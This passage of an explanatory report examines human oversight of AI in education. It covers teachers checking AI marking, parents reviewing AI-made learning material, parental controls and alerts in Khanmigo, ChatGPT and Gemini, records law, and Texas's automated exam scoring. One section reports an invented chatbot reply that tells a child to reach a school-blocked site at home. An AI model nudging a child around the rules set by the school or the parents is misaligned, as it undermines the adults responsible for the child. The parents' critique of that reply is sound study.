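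Marking one script online with a checklist is much easier than marking a class set, and a tired teacher might do worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, time pressure made anchoring stronger, and people with more professional experience relied on the AI less. But more experienced people could also ignore good advice.

There is little evidence from schools beyond the Greek experiment. The 20 teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) did not treat the AI's output as final, but that finding comes from volunteers' own reports and platform logs, and the study planted no errors for them to catch. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), a registered experiment that was due to finish in July 2026, may be a better test. Its planned 3,000 teachers mark a real script with no AI, an ordinary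 chatbot, or an assistant built to be either fair or harsh, and it includes the group that the earlier experiment lacked. Because it concerns marks, it won't show whether teachers catch a misleading comment.

### Ways to keep the reviewer independent

The obvious way to prevent anchoring is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. The Princeton tool did this for marks by showing its draft comment only after the assistant had graded the answer, so the draft could affect what the assistant wrote but not the mark already given. Mahinpei and colleagues did not test whether this order led to fewer mistakes.

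Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, tested whether it helps people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. They asked 59 trainee teachers to predict students' final grades from eight facts, including absences and earlier marks. Half saw an AI prediction first, and half made their own prediction, then saw the AI's and could revise. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those who decided first were less confident in their answers. This is weak evidence against deciding first, because predicting a grade is partly guesswork, whereas a marker has the work in front of them, and the researchers did not plant errors for the trainees to catch. Deciding first is still a sensible precaution, but there is little direct evidence for it.

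Schools could use planted errors as a routine check, not only in research. A school might add 20 deliberately wrong marks to a term's AI output, half too harsh and half too lenient, and count how many the teachers corrected. The software would have to stop any planted errors that teachers missed from reaching pupils. If teachers caught 14 of the 20, their estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% range from roughly 48% to 85%. This estimate is crude but far more informative than an acceptance rate. No published school trial appears to have tested whether knowing about planted errors makes teachers more careful.

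Blind second marking, in which someone marks a sample without seeing the AI's judgements, answers the question that the 88.7% leaves open. Queen Mary University of London's *EduMark AI* describes a similar pilot, in which educators and an AI assessed the same anonymised work in parallel. The main drawback is the time it takes. The Michigan expert needed more than 13 hours for 60 essays, or about 13 minutes each, so blind-marking five essays from a class set with a similar rubric would take about an hour. This would give the teacher 175 comparisons that the AI could not have influenced.

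Schools can choose the sample at random or look for likely problems. Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) suggest that large gaps between AI and human marks could flag work for another look. This only works if the human marked independently, since a marker who follows the AI produces no gap. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that disagreement between AI models helps to pick out wrong marks on structured physics questions, but for essays it did worse than picking scripts at random.

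Warnings take less work than any of these, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context that warnings reduced how much people took on an AI's bias. But in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), high-school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading a short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not help. A warning about a specific error may work better than general advice, but the two studies' tasks and participants were too different to be sure.

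### Checking under ordinary working conditions

Jisc, a non-profit that provides digital services to British universities and colleges, encountered over-reliance and time-consuming checks in its year-long marking pilot. The pilot involves 38 institutions, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that AI marking may not save academics time in the long run.

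In the pilot, the educator reads the work and the AI's draft, then gives the software notes on both before it writes a second draft. The educator concentrates on the overall quality of the work, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed comments. Jisc considers this a way to save time without losing oversight. Its evidence so far comes from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations, which can help find practical problems but can't show how many errors the method prevents.

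Jisc says that Graide, one of the tools in the pilot, works without a large language model, by looking for patterns in a student's work and recommending comments based on what the educator wrote about similar work. This gives the educator a narrower reviewing job, which is to decide whether an earlier comment fits the new work. Times Higher Education reported in *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’, say organisers* (2026) that ten universities were using Graide, and that academics confirmed the marks and feedback before students got them. Because Graide learns from one person's comments, a mistake in them could be repeated on later work.

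A teacher working alone can face the same choices. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026), an engineering teacher, describes returning from two days of field trips in 2024 to about 450 unmarked assignments. He built a tool that drafted marks and comments against his rubric. One feature could return them to students before he had looked at them. A student later thanked Swanson for an encouraging comment that had led the student to redo his work. Swanson had never seen it. The comment was accurate and had helped, but the student believed his teacher had written it.

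In April 2026 Swanson replaced automatic return with review before release. A dashboard now shows him every draft mark and comment, and he can edit, reject or return them in one pass. He argues that a proper review means checking the work against the rubric, not glancing at a score and clicking approve. However, the dashboard shows him the AI's mark while he checks, the arrangement most likely to cause anchoring. Hiding the draft until he had entered a provisional mark, as the Princeton tool did, would be a small change.

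His students provide another check because, he writes, they readily tell him when the AI gets something wrong but would hesitate to question his own marking. Most of the errors they reported came from screenshots with a missing edge or handwriting too faint to read, and he gave the points back. Complaints like these can catch some harsh marks of the kind the Greek teachers were slow to correct. Students have much less reason to report a mark that is too high, so teachers have to find those themselves.

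## Parents check learning material before a child uses it: the PAiREd study

A four-year-old can't report a confusing question the way Swanson's students could report the AI's marking errors, so a parent has to check the material first. PAiREd, a research system from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lets parents do this for picture books. A language model drafts questions about each page, a parent can edit them, and then the parent or a small robot asks the child. *SET-PAiREd* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the system in 20 homes.

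### From a picture-book page to the reading session

The parent picks a book, a level such as preschool, and either maths or literacy. For each page, GPT-4o writes a question with four possible answers, an explanation of the right one, and encouraging words or a fun fact. The model was unreliable at counting things in pictures and sometimes mistook animals in clothes for people. The researchers therefore wrote a description of every page by hand, including the colour, number and position of the objects, and gave the model these descriptions along with the pictures. This prevented many errors before a parent saw anything, but it would be a lot of work for an app with thousands of books.

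One mother objected to a question about how many bugs with black bodies were flying, because she couldn't really tell from the picture. The model's answer may have matched the page description, but a child looking at the book would have had to guess. On the editing screen, the parent can rewrite such a question, have the model try again, or choose another concept, such as addition, and get new content for the page.

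Parents can also skip the editing screen and start the session at once. PAiREd therefore makes review before release optional, unlike CoGrader with its approval button.

During the reading, the parent decides who delivers each part by dragging icons for parent and robot into a driver's seat, a co-driver's seat or an exit. In "robot takeover", the robot reads everything aloud and the child presses its bumpers to repeat a part or move on. In "parent takeover", the parent does everything and the robot stays silent. In two other modes, they share the work, so a parent might read the story and leave the quiz to the robot.

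Parents can switch modes in the middle of a book as a fallback. If the bug question has slipped through review, a parent can take over and talk about the picture instead, but only if they are still in the room and listening. Taking over can also be difficult. One mother found that her child was too captivated by the robot to pay attention to her.

### One visit to each family

The researchers visited each family once, for two and a half hours. The children were three to five years old, and 17 of the 20 parents were mothers. Parents first wrote down real situations in which they had more or less skill, energy and time to help their child. They then reviewed drafts of two books, one for maths and one for literacy, while thinking aloud. Finally, they read both books with the child and the robot. Partway through, the researchers gave the parents a different situation, such as having a lawn to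 mow, and watched how the parents changed the robot's role. The researchers also recorded video and audio, interviewed the parents, and asked them to rate their child's skills before and after the reading.

These families were far from typical. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists for university staff. 85% of the mothers had at least a master's degree, and 80% of the households earned $100,000 or more. Most parents probably have less time and training to check an AI's work.

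### What parents looked for

Parents judged the drafts mainly by difficulty, variety and quality. Eleven of the 20 parents wanted questions that would challenge their child, while seven were wary of content that was too advanced, such as a question about capital letters for a child who didn't know them yet. Eight avoided very easy questions, except to build confidence. Eleven disliked repetition. To judge quality, nine considered whether the questions were clear and coherent, six considered the wording, and five considered whether the picture was clear enough. One mother doubted that her daughter would understand "front legs" and "back legs" in a picture that showed the animal from the front.

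Earlier, when the researchers asked parents about AI-generated content in general, 11 feared that it would be inappropriate for their child's age, for example violent or sexual. Seven feared inaccuracy, and two feared that children would ask the AI instead of thinking. But Ho and colleagues do not list accuracy among the main criteria parents applied to the actual drafts. Perhaps parents saw few mistakes, since the questions were simple and the researchers had already described the pages. The study therefore gives little evidence of whether parents would notice a wrong answer.

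Parents know a lot about their children, which is the usual argument for having them review material. After the reading session, however, they raised their ratings of what their children could do in harder maths and in recognising the sounds within words. These ratings are opinions rather than test results, and a child can get one answer in four right by guessing. Still, a parent who underestimates a child may delete a good question as too hard. Four parents also said they struggled to judge what children should be able to do at a given age. PAiREd helped a little by listing the concepts that preschoolers learn, some of which parents had never considered.

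### What happens on a busy evening

Ho and colleagues asked parents how they would use the editing screen in different situations. Some parents gave more than one answer.

| What parents said they would do | Short of time or energy | Enough time and energy |
|---|---|---|
| Review and edit in detail | – | 8 |
| Skim and make small edits | 9 | 6 |
| Use the drafts without review | 6 | – |
| Reuse material they had already checked | 3 | – |
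| Not use the system | 2 | 3 |

Some parents had reasons besides lack of time for not reviewing the material closely. Six would skim it at most, because detailed editing felt like too much effort or they doubted their own questions would be better. Another would rather spend the time playing an imaginative game with her daughter.

The parents were also describing how they imagined using the system, and what they actually do may differ. One mother said she would skim the drafts, would avoid the system if she couldn't supervise, and might let the robot take over while she went for a walk.

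Reusing material they have already checked is probably the most practical option for tired parents. They can use it for many evenings after one careful review, and young children often want the same book again anyway.

### ParPal and FamLearn are the same trial

Older children have homework in several subjects, and more than one adult may help. The ParPal system helps caregivers plan this work. They enter the week's learning goals, the subjects they prefer and when they are free. GPT-4o splits the goals into small tasks, assigns them to adults and puts them on a shared timetable, which the family can change. Caregivers can also ask a chatbot how to explain a problem, or upload a photo of homework for it to check. The child doesn't use the system directly, so an adult sees everything first.

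*ParPal* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-week trial with 11 Chinese families. *Learning Together* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-week trial of a system called FamLearn, also with 11 families. These are almost certainly the same trial, so the evidence comes from 11 families rather than 22. Both papers list 11 mothers, ten fathers and two grandmothers, and their tables match family by family, including the number of tasks each person completed. *Learning Together* also calls the system ParPal in places.

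The two papers differ on how the trial went. Li, Xie and colleagues write that caregivers in each family shared the completed tasks evenly. Chen and colleagues write that over half of the families stopped doing the tasks the system assigned but kept using its tutoring help. The logs fit Chen and colleagues' account better. Six families completed only one main task each, and two families did more than half of the roughly 160 smaller ones. In one household the mother did 14 and the father four.

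One reason may be the quality of the plans. In a separate test, two experts rated weekly plans that GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, both now outdated, had written for ten invented families. The plans covered the learning goals well but scored lowest on whether a family could carry them out, with averages of 2.43 and 2.50 out of 3. One plan had a grandfather lead English vocabulary practice, although his role was to check that tasks were finished and nothing suggested that he knew English. Another scheduled the second and third cleanings of the same desk within one half-hour session. Some tasks fell at times when no adult was free.

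A parent would easily spot these mistakes because they are about the family, not the subject. Other faults are harder to see. One plan for memorising an English passage had two sessions five days apart with no practice in between. This would look reasonable to a parent who knew nothing about how people memorise.

The experts also marked plans down for needless joint work, such as asking both parents to rate the child's Chinese and English. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to account for the effort coordination takes. However, the instructions printed in their paper required every family member to participate, so the designers may have caused part of the problem.

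### How many mistakes do parents catch?

No published study appears to have measured what share of AI errors parents catch. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 studies of families and language models in *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory*. Many of the systems studied rely on parents to review the AI's output, but Luo and colleagues call the work of checking and repairing it "weakly documented". In the parents and caregivers section of Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository* (2026), none of the 30 summaries on the opening page mentions such a measurement.

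In two other studies, people failed to report most errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The adult learners in the chatbot experiment by Li and colleagues had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Neither figure applies directly to parents. Parents should do much better when checking how many ducks are on a page, but might not when checking an explanation of chemical bonding.

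Misplaced trust could make parents less careful. According to *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025), many parents wrongly believe that AI platforms verify their information. One mother in the PAiREd study assumed the content had more research behind it because it came from an AI.

Some parents also use AI to check finished homework so that they don't have to solve every problem themselves, according to interviews with caregivers before the ParPal trial. Nine of the 11 families in the trial later used ParPal's homework-checking feature. This saves time, but a parent who hasn't worked out the answer has nothing to compare with the AI's marking. If the AI marks a correct answer wrong, the child may be the only one who can object.

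Other parents learn from the AI first and then teach the child in their own words. This could catch errors, since it is hard to explain something that doesn't make sense. But a parent who finds a wrong explanation convincing will pass it on, and the child may trust it more because it comes from a parent.

Researchers could plant errors in learning material to measure what share parents catch, as they could with teachers. The material would need to suit different ages and include unsuitable questions and misleading explanations as well as wrong answers. It would be especially useful to know at what age parents' knowledge of their child stops making up for what they don't know about the subject.

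### The checking falls on whoever already does the homework

Reviewing AI output adds work to evenings that may already be full, and families don't share that work equally. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Chinese parents of children in the first three years of school for *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education*. Mothers were mainly responsible for homework in ten households, fathers in three, and both parents in five. The sample is small, and the researchers chose parents who often helped with homework and found it difficult. But they cite a survey in which 67.5% of mothers had the main responsibility, and report that parents' weekly tutoring time for primary-school children had risen from 3.7 to 5.9 hours. Checking AI output for ten minutes on five evenings a week would add about 14% to those 5.9 hours.

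AI may save some of that time elsewhere, but Luo and colleagues found no evidence of a net reduction in families' workload. Recording who does what could help parents share the work more fairly, and several couples in the ParPal trial said it made them appreciate each other's efforts. One mother warned that the numbers could also set mothers against fathers, since they don't show why one parent did less in a given week.

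In several of the families that Wang, Zhang and colleagues interviewed, fathers took maths and mothers took Chinese and English, so a mother may have to review maths when the father is travelling. One mother had to correct the AI's generic answers because they didn't match what the school wanted. A parent who doesn't know the school's requirements might not notice the mismatch.

A parent's language skills also affect what they can check. A mother in the same study valued a pen that reads English words aloud because parents don't always know the pronunciation. For the same reason, she would struggle to tell if the pen got a word wrong. The PAiREd study included only parents and children who could communicate in English, so it can't show how well parents review material in a language they barely read.

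Even when a parent reviews AI material, the child may also miss out on the skill the exercise is meant to teach. One tired mother had an AI write an essay, made a few quick edits and gave it to her child to copy. The essay may have been good, but the child got practice in copying rather than writing.

### Tools that help the parent with the subject

One way to address the knowledge gap is to give parents the correct solution before they help. *Combining Large Language Models with Tutoring System Intelligence* (Venugopalan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for school algebra. A child who is stuck presses a button, and a parent gets a text message with a link to a live view of the child's work. If the equation is 6x = 12, the parent sees a suggested next step, such as dividing both sides by 6, and up to three messages to choose from, such as a question about what the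 child understood from the last hint. The parent can edit a message before sending it.

A conventional tutoring program works out the next step from the rules of algebra, so that step should be reliable. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, writes only the messages, and it is given the correct steps and the child's latest attempt. The researchers saw invented maths in early versions, which gave the model little of this information. They saw none once the model had the steps, but they checked only about 50 to 80 messages for each version, so they could have missed rare errors.

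This makes checking much easier for a parent who has forgotten algebra. If a message suggests subtracting 6, the parent can see that it doesn't match the step on the screen. The approach needs a program that can work out correct steps, which is possible for equations but not for essays or history.

Ten parents and other caregivers tried the tool. Six preferred help with the maths over suggestions for encouraging the child, which one dismissed as "just filler". One parent said the suggestions helped because "you might say the wrong thing". Six of the nine who commented on length found the messages too long to take in while tutoring. One participant with limited English answered some of the researchers' questions in Chinese, and messages in the parent's own language would clearly help. The study didn't test whether the parents caught more errors or whether the children learned more.

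Shorter messages might help with checking as well as speed. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* reports that learners were better at spotting faulty logic when a chatbot's replies were less wordy. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Parents also can't use a warning to decide which messages to check if it appears on every message.

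## Parents oversee a child's conversations with a chatbot

Parents can't approve every reply from a chatbot that a child uses alone, but they can decide whether the child has access, read the conversation afterwards, or rely on software to alert them. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 parents in the United States about how they would want to moderate their children's use of chatbots.

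### Twelve invented exchanges

The researchers showed the parents short exchanges, each with one child's question and one reply, both written by GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. One copy of the model received a description of an imaginary child, including age band, personality and family income, and wrote a question that child might ask. A second copy answered it, and a third removed duplicates. The process ran until a batch of 20 contained nothing new, which left 160 exchanges. The researchers then cut these to 66 by hand.

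Four other parents, all acquaintances of the researchers, rated the 66 exchanges for realism and for how much each would worry them. The team kept those that seemed more realistic than not and that drew different levels of concern from the four parents. It then dropped three that hadn't worried the parents, leaving 12. Some of the later disagreement therefore results from how the exchanges were selected, and ratings from four acquaintances are weak evidence of realism.

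The 24 interviewed parents had children aged 6 to 18. Each reviewed an average of about seven exchanges in 45 minutes. The interviewer asked how concerned they were and why, how they would change the chatbot's reply, and whether and how they would want to know about the exchange. If a parent wasn't concerned at all, the interviewer moved on to the next exchange, so the data on what parents wanted covers only exchanges that concerned them at least a little.

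### What worried parents, and what they would change

Parents worried most often about the child's question, and 20 of the 24 parents thought at least one question might reveal harmful intentions. One imaginary child wanted to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught, and another wanted a really mean joke to use on someone at school. The chatbot refused to help with the fire and toned down the joke, but parents still wanted to know why the children had asked. Thirteen parents said a reply had missed what the child meant, and eight found a reply unsuitable for the child's stage of development, usually because it was too complex. One parent objected to the word "asphyxiation" in an answer about leaving the stove on.

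A parent who reads a chat to catch the AI's mistakes also learns what is on the child's mind, and many of these parents cared more about that than about the mistakes. This makes it hard to oversee the chatbot without also monitoring the child.

| Change that parents wanted in at least one reply | Parents (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Correct the child's thinking, for example by explaining the risk | 19 |
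| Ask why the child wants to know, or offer emotional support | 17 |
| Send the child to a parent, another adult or a support service | 16 |
| Refuse, or leave out part of the reply | 14 |
| Suit the language and ideas to the child's age | 9 |

Parents often wanted different changes to the same reply. When a child asked for the easiest way to open a door without a key, the chatbot said only that it couldn't help. One parent thought this made it seem broken, because the question could have more than one meaning. Another wanted it to tell the child that a locked door is locked for a reason, though that wouldn't help a child locked out of her own house. In a different conversation, the chatbot told a story about guilt after a friend's death. One parent wanted no story, while another thought it might suit older teenagers but not a nine-year-old.

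### A reply about a blocked website

In one exchange, a child asked how to access a social platform the school had blocked. The chatbot warned that getting around the block could lead to trouble and explained that such blocks help keep students safe and focused. It suggested asking school staff for access, using approved resources, or waiting to use the site at home or on a personal data plan. It also offered to find alternatives the school allowed.

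The reply is polite and discourages breaking the school's rules, so most safety filters would probably let it through. But a few parents worried that suggesting the child use the site at home would give the child the idea of doing so. If the family has also banned the site, a child who follows the suggestion gets around the school's rule by breaking the parents' rule. The software can't account for the family's ban unless someone enters it.

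Other parents found different faults. One said the chatbot dealt with the rule-breaking but ignored why the child wanted the site. Another said the phrase "but I have to be clear" would have made them angry even as an adult. A third wanted the reply to suggest talking to a parent or another adult at home, and a fourth wanted it to offer apps that children are allowed to use.

A reply that met all these wishes might ask what the child hoped to do on the site, explain the block in a friendlier tone, suggest a permitted app and mention talking to a parent. It would leave out the tip about home. Such a reply would suit a ten-year-old better, but it might irritate a 17-year-old who only wanted to know whether the site was available at home.

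### When parents want to know

Twenty parents wanted an alert about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Many wanted more than one of these. Only one wanted to be present while the child used the chatbot. Some wanted alerts to include advice on how to respond, or wanted a notice when the child kept returning to the same topic.

Parents of younger children were more likely to want transcripts, while parents of teenagers tended to prefer alerts. Each parent tended to want the same kind of access regardless of the topic. This suggests a product could let families choose one level of access for each child, without a separate setting for every topic.

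These counts show how many of the 24 parents raised a wish at least once, and they can't be generalized to all parents. Of the 21 parents whose child had used a chatbot, 11 said they had monitored or adjusted that use in some way, and this figure can't be generalized either. It could include parents who only looked over their child's shoulder, so fewer than 11 may have used a product's parental controls.

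### What Khanmigo, ChatGPT and Gemini offer

Khanmigo is Khan Academy's AI tutor. Its parent subscription covers up to ten children, according to Khan Academy's *For parents*. Parents can read every conversation in full, and a red notice appears under any that the software has flagged, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?*

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent and a teenager first link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off features such as voice and image generation. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents can't read the teenager's conversations. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent gets a notice if the teenager does.

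Gemini offers parents the least oversight. Google lets parents of children under 13 turn it on or off through Family Link, its parental-control app, and emails them when the child first uses it. Google's guidance for parents mentions no way for them to read the chats. *Google could soon let parents set daily Gemini time limits* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the Family Link control as all or nothing but reports signs that Google is working on a daily limit. On 1 December 2026 Google announced an assistant that lets parents adjust Family Link settings by asking, which should make the settings easier to use (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*).

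| | Khanmigo, bought by a parent | ChatGPT, linked teen account | Gemini, child under 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the parent read chats? | Yes, in full | No | No such feature described |
| What can the parent block? | Access for each child | Certain hours and features | All access |
| What triggers an alert? | Inappropriate, harmful or unsafe content | Serious self-harm concerns, signs of disordered eating, or account closure over violence | First use only |
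| Does a person check first? | No check described | Yes, for self-harm and eating concerns | – |

Khanmigo comes closest to what the interviewed parents wanted, but it is a tutor, and children ask general chatbots about much more than schoolwork. ChatGPT sends alerts about only a few serious dangers. Probably none of the 12 exchanges, including the one about the fire, would have triggered an alert.

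### Accounts from a school work differently

Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* says that when a child gets Khanmigo through a school district, an alert about a flagged chat goes to the teacher who set the assignment, or to the child's main class teachers if there was no assignment. A parent with a linked account gets no alert but can still find the flagged chat in the child's history. If a child writes something alarming at nine in the evening, a teacher may not see the alert until morning, even if a parent is at home and could respond sooner.

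Districts can have the software also alert administrators to more serious cases. But the list of administrators starts empty, and only teachers get these alerts until someone adds a name, according to Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?*. The teachers' emails also look the same however serious the problem is, so an urgent one could get lost among notices about swearing.

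OpenAI's instructions for parents refer to personal accounts and don't cover accounts issued by a school. Schools manage the Google accounts they issue. A lawsuit filed in California in November 2026 concerns this kind of arrangement. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that the parents of a 13-year-old girl claim she planned a potential suicide using Google's AI on a school-issued laptop. Her lawyers allege in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that months of chats produced no alert to the school or her parents. According to a blog's summary of the complaint, Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the school's separate monitoring software eventually flagged a document she had written, and adults stepped in. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the safeguard that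 worked was separate from the chatbot and responded to a document rather than to the chats.

### From a message to an alert

An alert is a form of routing, but here the score estimates how likely a message is to be dangerous, so a high score sends the conversation to a person.

When ChatGPT's system launched, Jackson (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* that software flags a possible danger and passes the exchange to trained staff. If the reviewers find a serious concern, the parent gets an email, text message or app notification. The notice names the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but it doesn't include the chat. Khanmigo's software sends its notice automatically, so the parent or teacher who opens it is the first person to judge whether the danger is real.

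An invented example shows why a company might want its staff to check flagged conversations before alerting parents. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve a serious danger. The software catches 67 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (999). Without a check, about 15 families would get a false alarm for every one that got a real warning, and parents might soon stop taking the alerts seriously. But checking takes time, and a reviewer may dismiss a real danger.

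### How many warnings go missing

In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a test of ChatGPT's version for teenagers. The testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. The test triggered two parent alerts across 450 prompts overall, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

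Some of the 450 prompts may not have called for an alert, and one alert can cover a whole conversation, so the two alerts sent don't show that the system misses 99.6% of dangers. OpenAI also warns that alerts may not work for the first few hours after linking, which could explain some of the lack of alerts on new accounts. But this means a parent who links accounts because of an immediate worry could have no protection when they most want it.

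Detection software also misses a lot when researchers test it separately. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, cite a 2025 study in which even the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges between young people and AI. Newer systems may do better. In the 100 studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, researchers had proposed many safeguards for young people but tested few.

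Google may soon alert parents too. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unreleased text in Google's Android app warning children that Gemini will notify a parent if it detects chats about self-harm. Schenck worries that the warning could stop teenagers from mentioning such problems. Leaving out the warning would avoid this, but teenagers who discovered the alerts later might feel betrayed.

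### Should parents read the transcripts?

The best argument for reading the transcripts is that safety alerts don't catch ordinary mistakes. If a chatbot teaches a child a wrong rule for dividing fractions, nothing in the chat looks dangerous. A parent who knows the maths and reads the transcript can correct the rule that evening, rather than hoping the child mentions it or shows them the screen. One interviewed parent also wanted the full exchange because it would reveal more about what the child was thinking.

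Reading every message soon becomes impractical, however. If a child exchanges 2,000 messages a month and each takes ten seconds to read, a parent would need more than five hours a month. A parent might manage to read the chats about one piece of homework, or a few chats picked at random.

Privacy is the main objection. Only a few of the 24 parents raised it unprompted, and some said that safety should come first. No children were interviewed, and they might well have disagreed. Driscoll and colleagues suggest making privacy the default and having parents give a reason and a time limit when they want to see more. Saha and colleagues describe a similar shift in research on online safety, from parental monitoring towards involving young people in managing their own safety, because strict controls can damage trust and independence.

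Many children tell chatbots things they may not want a parent to read. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Open Problem*, summarise a Common Sense Media survey in which 49% of children said they had used AI for advice and 37% said they had confided in it. Of those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, a quarter felt that it understood them better than most people do. Some children would therefore lose a lot if they stopped using chatbots this way because their parents could read the chats, though the survey doesn't show that they would stop.

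Children can also move to another chatbot. In the same survey, more than half of those who had access to an AI platform designed for children mostly used a different one, and only 4% named an educational or school platform as their most used. Estonian students used other platforms more often than their national learning app. They commonly complained that the app asked too many questions, and they switched when its responses didn't satisfy them. An app that showed their chats to parents could probably lose students too. A parent who reads every Khanmigo transcript may therefore see only a small part of what a child asks AI.

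Some families avoid the problem by using AI together. For *Building AI Literacy at Home*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten parents, then held focus groups with 13 Chinese families, each represented by a child aged 7 to 13 and one or both parents. The ten interviewed parents rarely let children use AI for learning on their own, but expected to loosen control as the children grew up and showed more self-discipline. A parent who sits with the child can question an answer at once, and the child knows the parent is there.

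Letting parents read the transcript of a ten-year-old's sessions with a homework tutor seems a small intrusion if the child knows about it, and it lets them correct mistakes. Sending parents an alert without the transcript is a fairer compromise for a 16-year-old who confides in a chatbot. But the alert protects the teenager only if it arrives, and the October test gives little reason to count on that.

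### What the law lets parents see

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents inspect their child's education records at any school that receives money from the federal Department of Education. The school has up to 45 days to respond. The law covers records that relate directly to a student and that the school, or a company acting for it, maintains. These should include AI-written marks and comments that the school keeps, and probably also the logs of an AI tutor that a company runs for the school. The right passes to the student when they turn 18 or enter college.

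FERPA does not generally require a school to keep such records, so an AI draft that a teacher has deleted may be gone by the time a parent asks for it. Parents can ask the school to correct an inaccurate or misleading record, but they can't use FERPA to challenge a teacher's judgement about a mark. FERPA also doesn't cover a child's personal ChatGPT account. A separate law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, lets parents of children under 13 ask an online service for the personal information it has collected from their child.

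Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to see a child's personal data belongs to the child. A parent can usually request the data for a young child, but the regulation sets no age at which children must do so themselves, and practice varies between countries. The school or company normally has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The same reasoning should apply to comments written by AI.

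The GDPR also applies to companies that families deal with directly, so a European teenager can request a copy of their own ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI. The parental controls don't show these conversations to parents, and it is much less certain that a parent could request them against the teenager's wishes. That would depend on the teenager's maturity and on national law.

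## Texas sends uncertain exam answers to human markers

In spring 2024 Texas pupils wrote 9,690,388 answers in the state reading tests. A parent can sometimes read everything an AI produces for one child, but a state exam produces far too much for that, so a confidence score helped to decide which answers a person would mark. The tests are part of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take from grade 3, at age eight or nine, into high school. Since December 2023 a computer program has marked all written answers in the English-language tests first, and people then mark at least a quarter of them. People mark every answer in the Spanish versions, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

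The program, an automated scoring engine made by the testing company Cambium Assessment, measures features of the writing, such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, and features of its meaning. It learned to convert these features into marks by training on answers that people had already marked. Texas Education Agency officials told The Texas Tribune (2024) that it isn't a chatbot and doesn't learn from one pupil's answer to the next. The latest detailed public account is the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, in which Cambium evaluates its own engine. The agency's *Technical Digest* page lists no newer report on automated scoring.

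### How the engine marks an essay

Each reading test has two short written answers and an essay. One short answer, worth 1 point, asks the pupil to rewrite one or more sentences clearly and correctly. The other, worth 2 points, is about a reading passage. When people mark an essay, two markers each give 0 to 3 for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions, such as spelling and grammar. Their marks add up to a score out of 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions.

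The engine imitates this pair of markers with two models, one trained to predict the first person's mark and the other to predict the second person's. Each model gives a probability to every possible mark. In an invented example, the probabilities for ideas might look like this:

| Mark for ideas | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% |

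A total of 3 can come from 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 or 3 + 0, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.36. Totals of 2 and 4 each have a probability of 0.23, and the others are less likely. The engine therefore awards 3 out of 6, although according to its own models there is a 64% chance that two people would have given a different total.

For short answers, both models predict the final human mark, and a further formula combines their predictions.

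### A percentile is not a probability

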